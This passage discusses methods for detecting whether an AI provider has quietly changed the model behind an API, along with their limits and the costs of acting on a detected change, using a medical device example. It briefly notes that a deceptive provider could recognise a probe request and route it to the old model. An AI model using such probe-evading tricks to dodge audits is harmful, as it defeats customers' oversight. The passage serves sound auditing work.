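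A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model, so *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give. Output also changes when an honest provider adjusts the randomness setting or adds a default system prompt, but these changes tend to shift all the answers together.

None of these methods measures safety. New graphics chips can shift a model's probabilities without making it more dangerous. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the measured difference accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap. Finding no difference is also weak evidence that nothing important has changed. The response to the letter "x" would stay the same if a provider switched off a separate safety filter, and a provider that wanted to deceive its customers could recognise the one-letter request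 and send it to the old model.

The methods are most useful for deciding when to run other tests. A medical device maker whose contract guarantees a fixed snapshot could use the one-letter request to check that the vendor hasn't changed the model, and repeat its clinical tests if the probabilities shift. Detecting the shift might take ten hours and cost less than a cent, but a radiologist might then have to spend 250 hours reading draft reports to find out whether it matters. The maker would have to decide whether to keep the device in use in the meantime.
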